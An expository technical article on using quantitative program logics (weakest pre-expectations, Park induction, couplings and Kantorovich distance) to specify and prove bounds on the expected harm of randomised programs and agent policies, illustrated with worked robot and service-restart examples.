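# Quantitative program logics as a language for specifying expected harm

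## What it means to bound the expected harm of a program

Program verification is the branch of computer science that proves what a program will do from its text, without running it. Ordinary verification uses true-or-false statements, such as "the program sorts the list" or "the program never reads past the end of a file". A quantitative program logic replaces these with numbers, so a proof can establish a claim like "on average, at most half the list survives". These logics were developed mainly for randomised algorithms, which make random choices to run faster but are sometimes wrong as a result. The same mathematics covers any program that acts at random and can do damage, so these logics are a candidate language for safety requirements on AI systems, such as "expected harm is at most 0.5" or "this policy does at most 0.2 more expected harm than that one".

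### Why an ordinary assertion falls short

Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation on which most program verification is still based. A Hoare triple, now written {P} C {R}, joins a precondition P, a program C and a postcondition R. It means that if P is true before C starts, R is true when C finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The program starts with remainder r = x and quotient q = 0, and while y ≤ r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. Hoare proves that at the end x = r + y × q and r < y, for any inputs. He notes that a triple guarantees R only if the program stops, so this one is still true when y = 0, even though the loop then runs forever.

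Now let the program flip coins. Suppose a warehouse robot carries a crate, and a variable called damage records the cost of whatever it breaks. Three programs for the trip differ only in how often they end in a collision (the number in square brackets is the probability of taking the left branch):

```
careful:   {damage := 4} [1/20] {damage := 0}
fast:      {damage := 4} [1/10] {damage := 0}
reckless:  {damage := 4} [9/10] {damage := 0}
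```

The triple {true} fast {damage = 0} is false, because some runs end in a collision. The triple {true} fast {damage ≤ 4} is true, but it also holds if reckless replaces fast. A triple requires R to hold in every final state the program can reach, so its truth depends only on which final states are possible, not on how likely they are. All three programs can reach the same two final states, so every Hoare triple true of one is true of the others, although their average damage is 0.2, 0.4 and 3.6. Therefore, no set of triples can express "damage at most 0.5 on average".

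The assertions describe single states, but the correctness of a randomised program is a property of its distribution of outcomes, as Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism*. True-or-false assertions can still work if they describe the whole distribution. *An Assertion-Based Program Logic for Probabilistic Programs* (Barthe, Espitau and colleagues, 2018) presents such a logic, Ellora, in which "the expected value of damage is at most 0.5" can be a postcondition. The more developed tradition keeps assertions about single states but makes them numerical. Barthe and colleagues note that this tradition needs a separate analysis for each probability or expected value and makes facts such as the independence of two variables awkward to capture, but that its calculations are mechanical and can handle choices that have no probability.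 That tradeoff seems worthwhile for a harm requirement, which usually comes down to one number.

### States, distributions and harm functions

A state is the values of all program variables at one moment. A probabilistic program C may draw random values, so running it from a starting state σ gives a distribution over final states. We write $\mu_C^\sigma(\tau)$ for the probability that C, started in σ, ends in τ. These probabilities can sum to less than 1, and the difference is the probability that C never stops. A run that never stops has no final state, so it adds nothing to any score of final states. This is a more dangerous form of Hoare's proviso, because a robot program that loops forever has expected harm 0, whatever the robot does while it loops.

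An expectation, in these logics, is a function from states to numbers from 0 to infinity. The word is unlucky. An expected value is a single number, the average of such a function over a distribution, and Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2020), in *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs*, warn their readers not to mix the two up. Morgan (1998), in *The Generalised Substitution Language extended to probabilistic programs*, gives the friendlier gloss that an expectation describes how much each state is "worth". A harm function H is an expectation with the worth read as badness: it gives each final state a harm score of zero or more. The expected harm of C from σ is then

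$$\mathbb{E}_C^\sigma(H) \;=\; \sum_{\tau} \mu_C^\sigma(\tau)\cdot H(\tau).$$

For fast, with damage itself as the harm function, the sum is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4.

Harm functions need not be program variables. The indicator bracket [φ] turns a true-or-false condition φ into a number, 1 in states where φ is true and 0 elsewhere, and with it one can write something like

$$H = 4\cdot[\text{crate broken}] + 100\cdot[\text{worker hurt}].$$

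No logic supplies the 4 and the 100. Somebody has to choose them.

### A small language with two kinds of choice

Most formal work on probabilistic programs, according to Apt and Olderog's survey *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), uses one small language, the probabilistic guarded command language or pGCL. McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, give its full syntax. Notation differs from paper to paper, but the constructs are these:

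| Construct | Written | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | skip | leaves the state as it is |
| Assignment | x := E | computes E in the current state and stores the result in x |
| Sequence | C₁ ; C₂ | runs C₁, then C₂ |
| Conditional | if (φ) {C₁} else {C₂} | runs C₁ if φ is true, otherwise C₂ |
| Probabilistic choice | {C₁} [p] {C₂} | runs C₁ with probability p, C₂ with probability 1 − p |
| Nondeterministic choice | {C₁} □ {C₂} | runs one of the two, with no probability assigned |
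| Loop | while (φ) {C} | repeats C as long as φ is true |

Unlike the other program constructs, nondeterministic choice has several interpretations. It can represent an adversary who picks the branch, a controller who picks it, or ignorance. Ignorance is the most common case. *Probably Hoare?* (Morgan, McIver and Sanders, 1999) points out that no real coin is exactly fair, so a realistic program can only guarantee a probability within some tolerance. If we know only that the robot collides on between one trip in twenty and one trip in ten, the appropriate model is {careful} □ {fast}.

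Such a program has a range of expected harms, here from 0.2 to 0.4, and a safety bound has to cover the top of the range. Much of the literature computes the bottom instead, because the function being averaged usually measures something wanted, such as the chance of a right answer. The worst case is then the minimum, a reading called "demonic". For a harm function, the worst case is the maximum. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) defines both. In one example, a program sets y to either 1 or 4 by nondeterministic choice, then flips a fair coin and sets x to y + 2 or y + 4. The expected final value of x is at least 4 and at most 7. If x measured harm, the figure to report would be 7, unless y were chosen by a controller who could be relied on to pick 1.

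A policy is a rule, written as a program or part of one, by which an agent chooses its actions. If □ marks the agent's own options, the policy determines which one is taken. Batz and colleagues build the policy into the program by narrowing the conditions on each branch until the program meets a given bound. Their opening example is the Monty Hall game, in which a contestant picks one of three curtains, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant may then switch. The one-line policy `switch := true` gives the contestant the best achievable chance of winning, 2/3.

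The order of random and adversarial choices matters too. Zilberstein and colleagues consider an adversary who tries to match a fair coin flip. If the adversary moves first, the probability of a match is exactly 1/2. If the coin is flipped first, the adversary can see the result and make that probability anything from 0 to 1. A harm bound proved for one order may therefore not hold for the other, so whoever writes the model has to decide which earlier outcomes the choices of an opponent or unknown environment can depend on.

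### Three forms of requirement

The simplest requirement caps the probability of a bad event B:

$$\Pr\nolimits_C^\sigma(B) \le \varepsilon.$$

AI safety papers often use this form. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) treats harm as a yes-or-no event and seeks upper bounds on its probability. A safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains the claim that harms without human malice have probability below 1 in 20,000, and splits that limit equally between scheming by an AI agent and mistakes. The bound may also depend on the starting state. *Quantitative Separation Logic* (Batz, Kaminski and colleagues, 2019) analyses a routine that is meant to delete a tree of n items but, because it runs on unreliable hardware, fails with probability p at each step. It deletes the whole tree with probability at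 least (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 90% guarantee for 100 items requires p below about 0.00105.

An expected-harm bound replaces the event by a score:

$$\mathbb{E}_C^\sigma(H) \le b.$$

A bound on expected harm reflects severity, which a bound on probability cannot. If a collision counted as 40 units of harm instead of 4, the fast program would still collide on one trip in ten, but its expected harm would rise from 0.4 to 4. *Quantitative Separation Logic* also has an example that doesn't involve harm, a list-reversing procedure that drops each element with probability 1/2. The procedure is useless for reversing lists, and labelling it "correct" or "incorrect" is beside the point, but one can usefully prove that the expected length of its result is at most half the original length.

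Every probability bound is an expected-harm bound with a particular harm function. Take H = [B], so that bad final states score 1 and all others 0. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_C^\sigma([B]) \;=\; \sum_{\tau \in B} \mu_C^\sigma(\tau)\cdot 1 \;+\; \sum_{\tau \notin B} \mu_C^\sigma(\tau)\cdot 0 \;=\; \Pr\nolimits_C^\sigma(B).$$

A method for proving bounds on expected harm thus proves bounds on probabilities at no extra cost.

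Sometimes the sensible demand is relative. Crossing a road carries some risk under any policy, and the question is how much a new policy adds. A comparison bound limits the difference between two policies:

$$\mathbb{E}_{C_1}^\sigma(H) - \mathbb{E}_{C_2}^\sigma(H) \le \delta.$$

If C₁ is fast and C₂ is careful, the difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's thesis for a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA, gives an example specification that sets an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This is a comparison bound with inaction as C₂.

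Upper bounds on the expected harm of two policies are not enough to compare them. If each policy has expected harm at most 0.5, the difference can be anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. Bounding how much more expected harm C₁ has than C₂ requires either an upper bound for C₁ and a lower bound for C₂, or a logic that handles both programs at once, typically by pairing their random outcomes (a coupling). Differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, is also a comparison between two runs.

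AI safety researchers want requirements like these because tests can find failures but can't show that none remain, while a guaranteed bound would let society set a level of safety and hold developers to it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument as part of its case for AI systems that come with proofs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares such bounds to the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but acknowledges that the methods of the time could not give strong bounds for frontier models.

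### From Kozen to McIver and Morgan

Dexter Kozen took the step from assertions to numbers. He gave probabilistic programs a mathematical meaning in papers of 1979 and 1981, then published a probabilistic dynamic logic in 1983 and 1985 that replaces logical formulas with real-valued functions of the state, with 1 for true and 0 for false. His language had probabilistic choice but no nondeterministic choice. Morgan regarded this as a serious loss because a specification has to be able to leave some choices open. For years, work on probabilistic programs remained separate from the rest of program development.

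In *Probabilistic predicate transformers* (1995), Morgan, McIver and colleagues at Oxford combined earlier constructions by Claire Jones and Jifeng He into a calculus that handles both probabilistic and nondeterministic choice. McIver and Morgan's 2005 book became the standard reference for it.

Was the move to numbers necessary, though? One could keep Hoare's triples and write a probability in front: "with probability at least p, {P} C {R}". For programs without nondeterminism, Morgan and colleagues say, this is equivalent to Kozen's approach. Once nondeterminism enters, it breaks down, and they show how with two programs that set x to A, B or C:

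```
fair:    {x := A} □ {{x := B} [1/2] {x := C}}
unfair:  {{x := A} □ {x := B}} [1/2] {{x := A} □ {x := C}}
```

There are eight possible postconditions on x, and for each of them the guaranteed probability is the same in both programs. So no triple with a probability in front can separate them. Now give the outcomes harm scores, 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C, and let an adversary settle each □. In fair the adversary gets 1 by choosing A, or an average of 1 by letting the coin decide. In unfair the coin falls first. The adversary then takes A over B on one side and C over A on the other, for an average of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. (Morgan and colleagues score the outcomes the other way round, as benefits, and get guaranteed values of 1 and 1/2.)

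The gap matters even when the only concern is the probability of an accident. Suppose fair and unfair are each followed by a second program that leads to an accident half the time from A, never from B and always from C. The adversary can then raise the accident probability to 1/2 after fair and to 3/4 after unfair, although the two programs on their own have the same probability bounds. A proof that works through a program piece by piece therefore needs general expectations at the intermediate steps, even when the final requirement is a plain probability.

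McIver and Morgan required each expectation to be a function whose values stay below some fixed number. This rules out a harm function that counts broken crates over a loop of unknown length. Later versions of the calculus, including the one Batz and colleagues use in their 2020 paper, remove this requirement and allow values up to infinity.

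## Computing expected harm backwards through a program

Expected harm is a sum over all final states, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many of them. The weakest pre-expectation calculus computes this sum without listing the final states. It starts with the harm function H at the end of the program text and carries it backwards, one statement at a time. The result is a function of the starting state, $\mathrm{wp}[\![C]\!](H)$, whose value at σ is the expected harm $\mathbb{E}_C^\sigma(H)$.

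### A rule for each construct

*Aiming Low Is Harder* (Hark, Kaminski and colleagues, 2020) lists the rules for programs without nondeterministic choice. The table below adds a row for that choice, in the version suited to harm. In the table, f is the expectation passed back from the next statement in the program.

| Construct C | wp⟦C⟧(f) |
|---|---|
| skip | f |
| x := E | f with E in place of x |
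| C₁ ; C₂ | wp⟦C₁⟧(wp⟦C₂⟧(f)) |
| if (φ) {C₁} else {C₂} | [φ] · wp⟦C₁⟧(f) + [¬φ] · wp⟦C₂⟧(f) |
| {C₁} [p] {C₂} | p · wp⟦C₁⟧(f) + (1 − p) · wp⟦C₂⟧(f) |
| {C₁} □ {C₂} | the larger of wp⟦C₁⟧(f) and wp⟦C₂⟧(f) |
| while (φ) {C₁} | the least X with X = [¬φ] · f + [φ] · wp⟦C₁⟧(X) |

Suppose the warehouse robot carries a fragile crate on one trip in four. It drives carefully with a fragile crate and fast otherwise:

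```
{fragile := 1} [1/4] {fragile := 0};
if (fragile = 1) {
  {damage := damage + 4} [1/20] {skip}
} else {
  {damage := damage + 4} [1/10] {skip}
}
```

The post-expectation is damage. In the careful branch, the assignment turns it into damage + 4 and skip leaves it unchanged, so the probabilistic choice gives 1/20 · (damage + 4) + 19/20 · damage = damage + 0.2. The fast branch likewise gives damage + 0.4. The conditional combines them into [fragile = 1] · (damage + 0.2) + [fragile ≠ 1] · (damage + 0.4). At the top of the program, each assignment to fragile selects one of these terms, so the result for every starting value of damage is 1/4 · (damage + 0.2) + 3/4 · (damage + 0.4) = damage + 0.35.

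These rules are monotone, which means that a larger post-expectation never gives a smaller pre-expectation. Without nondeterministic choice they are also linear, so the expected value of 4 · [crate broken] + 100 · [worker hurt] is 4 times the probability that the crate is broken plus 100 times the probability that the worker is hurt. Linearity can fail when an adversary makes nondeterministic choices. If the adversary can either break the crate or hurt the worker, but not both, the worst case for the sum is 100, while the separate worst cases add up to 104.

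### Loops as least fixed points

The rule for loops is different in kind, because it gives an equation instead of an answer. Write Φ for its right-hand side:

$$\Phi(X) \;=\; [\neg\varphi]\cdot f \;+\; [\varphi]\cdot \mathrm{wp}[\![C]\!](X).$$

A loop tests its condition, stops if the condition is false, and otherwise runs the body once and starts again. So its expected harm X must be a fixed point of Φ, meaning X = Φ(X). Φ may have several fixed points, and the rule takes the smallest.

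Applying Φ repeatedly to the function 0 shows why we take the smallest fixed point. After n rounds, the result Φⁿ(0) is the expected harm from runs that leave the loop within n tests of its condition, with all other runs counted as 0. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the pre-expectation of a loop that aborts after a limited number of iterations. As n grows, Φⁿ(0) includes more runs, and its limit includes every run that eventually stops. That limit is the least fixed point, and each Φⁿ(0) is a lower bound on it, as *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) points out.

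Take an agent that has to restart a service. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, and each failure adds 2 units of harm to a variable h:

```
done := 0;
while (done = 0) {
  {done := 1} [0.8] {h := h + 2}
}
```

With h as the post-expectation, the loop function is

$$\Phi(X) = [\text{done}\neq 0]\cdot h + [\text{done}=0]\cdot\bigl(0.8\cdot X(\text{done}:=1) + 0.2\cdot X(h:=h+2)\bigr).$$

When the program starts with done = 0 and h = 0, the values of Φ(0), Φ²(0), Φ³(0) and so on are 0, 0, 0.32, 0.448, 0.4864 and 0.49664. They approach 0.5 but never reach it. This limit is expected, because the agent fails 0.25 times on average before it succeeds, and each failure causes 2 units of harm.

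### Park induction

Nobody wants to compute a limit for every loop. The alternative is to guess the answer and check it. While the restart is unfinished, the expected final harm should be h plus some constant c for the failures still to come. The next attempt either succeeds, leaving h, or fails, leaving h + 2 and the same prospects as before. So c = 0.2 · (2 + c), which gives c = 0.5. The guess is therefore

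$$I = h + 0.5\cdot[\text{done}=0].$$

In a state where the restart is done, Φ(I) = h = I. In a state where it is not,

$$\Phi(I) = 0.8\cdot h + 0.2\cdot(h + 2 + 0.5) = h + 0.5 = I.$$

One pass through the loop leaves I unchanged on average. That is more than an upper bound needs, since it is enough if the pass does not increase I. The rule is called Park induction, after David Park's work of 1969:

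$$\text{if } \Phi(I) \le I, \text{ then } \mathrm{wp}[\![\text{while}\,(\varphi)\,\{C\}]\!](f) \le I.$$

The proof is short. Certainly 0 ≤ I, because expectations are never negative. Suppose Φⁿ(0) ≤ I for some n. Since Φ is monotone, Φⁿ⁺¹(0) ≤ Φ(I), and Φ(I) ≤ I by assumption, so Φⁿ⁺¹(0) ≤ I as well. Hence I lies above every Φⁿ(0), and therefore above their limit, which is the expected harm of the loop. ∎

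For the restart program, this gives an upper bound of h + 0.5 at the start, since the first line sets done to 0. If h starts at 0, the bound is exactly 0.5, so the program meets the requirement "expected harm is at most 0.5".

A looser guess also works. With h + 1 while the restart is unfinished, the check gives 0.8 · h + 0.2 · (h + 3) = h + 0.6, which is below h + 1, so the loop adds at most 1 unit on average. The guess h + 0.4 fails, because the check gives h + 0.48. That guess is too low, but a check can also fail when the guess is high enough. Suppose the guess is 0.5 when h = 0 and h + 100 for every other h, again while the restart is unfinished. All these values are true upper bounds, but the check fails at h = 0, where it gives 0.2 · 102 = 20.4, because it uses the guess for h = 2, which is far too high. An invariant's bounds have to be tight enough in every state the loop can reach,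 including those that the requirement doesn't mention.

Finding I is the hard part, and no algorithm can do it for every loop, but checking a candidate takes one pass through the loop body. The proof does not assume that the loop stops.

### Why lower bounds are harder

Comparing two policies requires a lower bound on one of them, which also shows how loose an upper bound is. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) add that proving that a randomised program stops with the right answer means proving a lower bound on the probability that it does.

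The obvious rule is Park induction with the inequalities turned round: if I ≤ Φ(I), then I is a lower bound. It is false, and the restart loop is enough to show it. Let

$$J = h + [\text{done}=0]\cdot\bigl(0.5 + 5^{h/2}\bigr).$$

When the restart is done, Φ(J) = h = J. When it is not, each failure raises h by 2 and so multiplies the last term by 5:

$$\Phi(J) = 0.8\cdot h + 0.2\cdot\bigl(h + 2.5 + 5\cdot 5^{h/2}\bigr) = h + 0.5 + 5^{h/2} = J.$$

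So J is another fixed point, and it therefore satisfies J ≤ Φ(J). Its value at h = 0 is 1.5, so the reversed rule would "prove" that a program with expected harm 0.5 has expected harm of at least 1.5. J would still be a fixed point if its exponential term were multiplied by a million, and the false bound would then be far larger.

The extra term grows fivefold with each failure, and each failure has probability one in five, so the term's average over all runs stays at 1 however many attempts the agent makes. This holds even though the probability that the loop is still running approaches zero, and the term is absent from every final state. Hark and colleagues give a counterexample of the same type, with a fair coin and a term that doubles.

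Keeping the candidate bounded doesn't help by itself. Hark and colleagues also consider `while (true) {skip}` with post-expectation 1, where the quantity to compute is the probability that the loop stops. That probability is 0, but the loop function is Φ(X) = X, so every function is a fixed point, including the constant 1.

### Conditions that repair the rule

Hark and colleagues repair the rule with the optional stopping theorem, a result from probability theory about when a game that is fair at every round is still fair on average at the moment the player quits. They assume that the loop body stops with probability 1 and that f and I are finite in every state. If I ≤ Φ(I), then I is a lower bound whenever one of the following is true:

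- For each starting state there is a fixed limit on the number of iterations, and Φⁿ(I) is finite for every n.
- The expected number of iterations is finite, I equals f wherever the loop has ended, Φ(I) is finite, and the expected size of the change in I over one iteration never exceeds some constant.
- The loop stops with probability 1, and both f and I stay below some constant.

The number of attempts in the restart loop is unlimited and h is unbounded, so only the condition on expected iterations can apply. The loop makes 1.25 attempts on average. The invariant I = h + 0.5 · [done = 0] equals h when the loop ends. A success lowers I by 0.5 and a failure raises it by 2, so the expected size of the change is 0.8 · 0.5 + 0.2 · 2 = 0.8 in every unfinished state. The condition therefore holds, which makes I a lower bound as well as an upper bound, and the expected added harm is exactly 0.5.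 For J, the same calculation gives 0.8 + 1.6 · 5^(h/2), which grows without limit as h increases, so J does not meet the condition.

Kura, Unno and Tsukada (2025), in *Supermartingales for Unique Fixed Points*, a paper for the 2026 PLDI conference on programming languages, attack the problem at its root. The reversed rule fails because Φ can have several fixed points, so they look for a range of functions in which it has only one. First find an upper bound U with Φ(U) ≤ U. Then let D(X) = Φ(X) − Φ(0), which is the part of Φ that passes through another iteration, and find a function R, finite in every state, with

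$$D(R) + U \le R.$$

Any I with I ≤ U and I ≤ Φ(I) is then a lower bound.

To see why, we can apply the inequality for R repeatedly, which shows that R is at least U + D(U) + D²(U) + …. Since R is finite, the terms Dⁿ(U) must shrink to 0. Dⁿ(U) is the gap between Φⁿ(U) and Φⁿ(0), so iterating down from U and up from 0 leads to the same limit, the least fixed point. Since I ≤ Φⁿ(I) ≤ Φⁿ(U) for every n, I is at most this limit.

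For the restart loop, we can take U = I. A suitable R is 2.25h + 1.75 while the restart is unfinished and h afterwards. The rule doesn't apply to J because J is above U.

The method also works for loops that may run forever, which Hark and colleagues' conditions exclude. In Kura and colleagues' main example, a counter x goes down by 1 with probability 1/3 and up by 1 with probability 2/3, and the loop stops when x reaches 0. The probability of stopping is (1/2)ˣ, so half of all runs from x = 1 never stop. Kura and colleagues prove this probability exactly, with U = (1/2)ˣ and R = 18 · (2/3)ˣ for x above 0. Earlier methods could only approach the value. For instance, Feng and colleagues' method tightens the loop condition so that the loop is sure to stop, then takes a bound for the tightened loop.

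If the counter goes up and down with equal probability, it reaches 0 with probability 1 but takes infinitely long on average. Kura and colleagues can prove that the probability of stopping is at least 0.999, or any other number below 1, but not that it is 1. Their proof also requires Φ to respect averages. Φ no longer does this once it contains a maximum, so the basic rule does not cover nondeterministic choice. Batz and colleagues extend the conditions of Hark and colleagues to programs with nondeterministic choice, a problem Hark and colleagues had left open.

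### Adversaries and controllers

Now let an adversary interfere with the restart. Before each attempt, the adversary may lower the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.5:

```
while (done = 0) {
  {{done := 1} [0.8] {h := h + 2}}
  □
  {{done := 1} [0.5] {h := h + 2}}
}
```

To bound harm from above, the rule for □ takes the larger value. One candidate for the bound is I = h + 2 · [done = 0]. Without interference, an attempt gives 0.8 · h + 0.2 · (h + 4) = h + 0.8. With interference, it gives 0.5 · h + 0.5 · (h + 4) = h + 2. The maximum is h + 2, which equals I, and Park induction holds for the maximising rule as before, so the expected added harm is at most 2. An adversary who always interferes reaches this bound, since the agent then fails once on average. The bound is the same if the adversary can pick any success probability between 0.5 and 0.8, because 0.5 is still the worst.

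Taking the smaller value instead gives an expected added harm of 0.5, a quarter of the real worst case. This mistake is easy to make because papers define the symbol wp differently. Basgöze and colleagues define it with the minimum and leave the maximising version to the reader. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) defines it with the maximum, although the two papers appeared in the same year and share three authors. Anyone who takes a harm bound from a verification tool should first check whether the tool computes the minimum or the maximum.

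A minimising tool is still usable if harm cannot exceed some value M. The user takes M − H, the harm avoided, as the post-expectation, has the tool compute its minimum expected value, and subtracts the result from M. Runs that never stop add nothing to the expected harm avoided, so this method counts them as causing harm M. The answer is therefore always an upper bound on expected harm, and it is exact if the program stops with probability 1 whatever the adversary does. The method does not work for the restart loop, where h has no upper bound.

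Batz and colleagues prove that the maximum and minimum from the calculus are the largest and smallest expected rewards in a Markov decision process, the standard model for planning under uncertainty. The reward is the value that the post-expectation assigns to the final state, so when the post-expectation is a harm function, the reward is harm. Sometimes no policy attains the largest value. In one of their examples, a program can add 1 to n any number of times before it stops, and the post-expectation is n/(n + 1). The calculus gives a maximum of 1, although every run that stops has a reward below 1.

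When the choices belong to the agent, the minimum is the right thing to compute, because the question is whether some policy keeps harm low enough. Another loop in the same paper flips a fair coin in each round. On heads it stops, and on tails the agent must either square x or add 1 to it. Suppose x is harm. The invariant is x + 1 while the loop is running, since

$$\tfrac12\cdot x + \tfrac12\cdot\min(x^2+1,\; x+2) \;\le\; x+1.$$

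The policy follows from the minimum. It squares x when x² ≤ x + 1, meaning x is at most about 1.618, and adds 1 otherwise. The invariant that proves the bound also proves that this policy meets it.

Such a policy is optimal only for the post-expectation it started from, so a small oversight in the post-expectation can matter a lot. Verscht and colleagues describe a robot that moves towards a goal. A fast move covers two units and breaks the robot with probability 0.3, while a slow move covers one unit and breaks it with probability 0.05. The post-expectation is 1 if the robot's final position is at or beyond the goal. With the goal five units away, the best policy makes three slow moves and then a fast one, and succeeds with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86. But the program moves the robot before it determines whether the robot breaks, so a breakdown on the last move still counts as success. This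 policy breaks the robot with probability 1 − 0.95³ · 0.7 ≈ 0.40, compared with 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23 if it moved slowly all the way.

The paper itself studies a different trade-off, between reaching the goal and saving time. Verscht and colleagues consider several post-expectations at once and compute every combination of expected values that policies can achieve or approach. One could add the probability of a breakdown as a further objective.

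### Programs that never stop

Consider the worst possible restart, one that never succeeds:

```
while (true) {h := h + 2}
```

The condition is never false, so Φ(X) is X with h + 2 in place of h. The function 0 satisfies 0 = Φ(0), so it is the least fixed point, and the expected final harm is 0. Park induction with I = 0 is a valid proof of this. The program does unlimited harm, but the calculation counts none of it because the program never reaches a final state.

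It gets worse if the agent chooses a policy to minimise final harm. Suppose h is already 2, and in each round the agent can either stop or add 2 more units of harm:

```
while (done = 0) {{done := 1} □ {h := h + 2}}
```

The final harm is 2 if the agent stops now and 0 if it never stops. The minimising calculus therefore gives 0, and the policy that attains this value does harm forever.

One remedy is to prove separately that the program stops with probability 1. A more direct one is to charge for harm when it happens. Basgöze and colleagues include a statement cost(r), which leaves all variables alone and adds r to the running total:

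$$\mathrm{wp}[\![\text{cost}(r)]\!](f) = r + f.$$

With 0 as the post-expectation, the pre-expectation is the expected total of all the charges. *Highly Incremental* (2026) also places rewards inside the program and uses 0 as the post-expectation. Kura and colleagues measure running time with a statement called tick, which charges 1.

The endless loop becomes `while (true) {cost(2)}`, with loop function Φ(X) = 2 + X. Starting from 0, the iterates are 2, 4, 6 and so on, and the only fixed point is infinity. No finite I satisfies 2 + I ≤ I, so the loop has no finite invariant. In the restart program, cost(2) replaces h := h + 2 and the variable h disappears. The expected total is the least solution of c = 0.2 · (2 + c), which is 0.5 as before. In the last example, with cost(2) in place of the assignment, the agent chooses between no further harm and at least 2 units more, so the minimising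 policy stops at once.

Park induction works unchanged when steps add harm, since adding a constant keeps Φ monotone. A finite upper bound on expected harm now also includes harm from runs that never end. Lower bounds still need extra conditions, as an example from Kura and colleagues shows. A counter goes down with probability 2/3 and up with probability 1/3, and each step adds 1 to the total. From x, the expected total is 3x, but 3x + 2ˣ − 1 also solves the fixed-point equation.

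Adding up harm as a program runs doesn't always show which of two agents is safer if they are supposed to run indefinitely. An agent that does 2 units of harm with probability 0.01 at each step has an infinite expected total, and so does one that is ten times safer, with a probability of 0.001. The totals differ only if the program includes a time limit or some chance of ending at each step. With a limit of 1,000 steps, they are 20 and 2. Long-run averages would also separate the agents, but Batz and colleagues leave those out of their method.

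## Comparing two policies by pairing their runs

Comparing two policies through separate proofs requires a lower bound on the expected harm of one of them, and lower bounds are harder to prove than upper bounds. Following one run of each policy side by side and bounding the gap between their harms directly requires only upper bounds.

*Probabilistic Couplings For Probabilistic Reasoning* (Hsu, 2017) explains why a proof can pair the runs of two policies. Neither policy's expected harm depends on how its random draws relate to the other's. A proof can therefore assume whatever relation is most convenient, for example that both robots see the same coin flips.

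### Couplings

Suppose policy A causes 10 units of harm with probability 0.10 and otherwise none, while policy B causes 10 units with probability 0.08 and otherwise none. Their expected harms are 1.0 and 0.8, a difference of 0.2.

A coupling is a joint distribution over pairs of outcomes that has A's distribution as one side and B's as the other. Here it has to divide the probability among four kinds of pair, so that A does harm in 0.10 of the total and B in 0.08. There are many ways to do this:

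| Coupling | Both do harm | Only A | Only B | Neither | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared draw | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| Independent runs | 0.008 | 0.092 | 0.072 | 0.828 | 1.64 |
| Never both | 0 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.8 |

In the shared draw, both policies use the same random number between 0 and 1. A does harm if the number is below 0.10, and B does harm if it is below 0.08. The last column is 10 times the probability that exactly one of them does harm.

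Each of these gaps is a valid upper bound on the difference in expected harm. For any coupling μ of the two policies,

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_A(H)-\mathbb{E}_B(H)\bigr| \;=\; \bigl|\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}[H(x)-H(y)]\bigr| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\bigl|H(x)-H(y)\bigr|.$$

The equality holds because the two sides of μ are the policies' own distributions. The inequality holds because positive and negative gaps can cancel in an average unless we take their absolute values first. With independent runs, the pairs where only A does harm contribute 0.92 and those where only B does contribute 0.72. The true difference is 0.92 − 0.72 = 0.2, but the bound is their sum, 1.64. With the shared draw, there are no pairs where only B does harm, so the bound equals the true difference of 0.2.

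Even the best coupling can give a bound far above the true difference in expected harm. Policy A and a third policy that always does 1 unit of harm both have expected harm 1. Because the third policy has only one outcome, only one coupling exists, and its expected gap is 0.1 · 9 + 0.9 · 1 = 1.8, so the inequality cannot be used to prove that their expected harms are equal.

The shared draw is a coupling in which B never does more harm than A. Hsu shows that whenever such a coupling exists, B is at most as likely as A to reach any given level of harm. This relation, called stochastic domination, is stronger than a bound on average harm.

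### Two distances between distributions

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It also equals the smallest probability, over all couplings, that the paired outcomes differ. A coupling attains this minimum if it pairs each outcome with itself as often as both distributions allow and spreads the remaining probability over unequal pairs. For the harms of A and B, the distance is 0.02. The coupling puts 0.08 on "both do harm", 0.90 on "neither", and the remaining 0.02 on "only one does harm", which matches the shared draw.

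The Kantorovich distance takes account of how far apart the outcomes are. Given a function d that measures the gap between two outcomes, it is the smallest expected gap over all couplings:

$$K_d(\mu_1,\mu_2) \;=\; \inf_{\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}[d(x,y)].$$

If d is 1 for different outcomes and 0 for equal ones, the Kantorovich distance is the total variation distance. If d is the difference in harm, |H(x) − H(y)|, the distance is 0.2 for A and B. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) states the inequality above as a theorem: the absolute difference of two expected values is at most the Kantorovich distance. This version also allows a different function for each program, so the two policies need not share a harm function.

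If no outcome does more than M units of harm, the difference in expected harm is also at most M times the total variation distance. For A and B this gives 10 · 0.02 = 0.2, the same bound as the Kantorovich distance gives. The total variation bound is loose when harms differ slightly but often. A policy that always does 3 units of harm and one that always does 3.01 have total variation distance 1, the largest possible, while their Kantorovich distance is 0.01.

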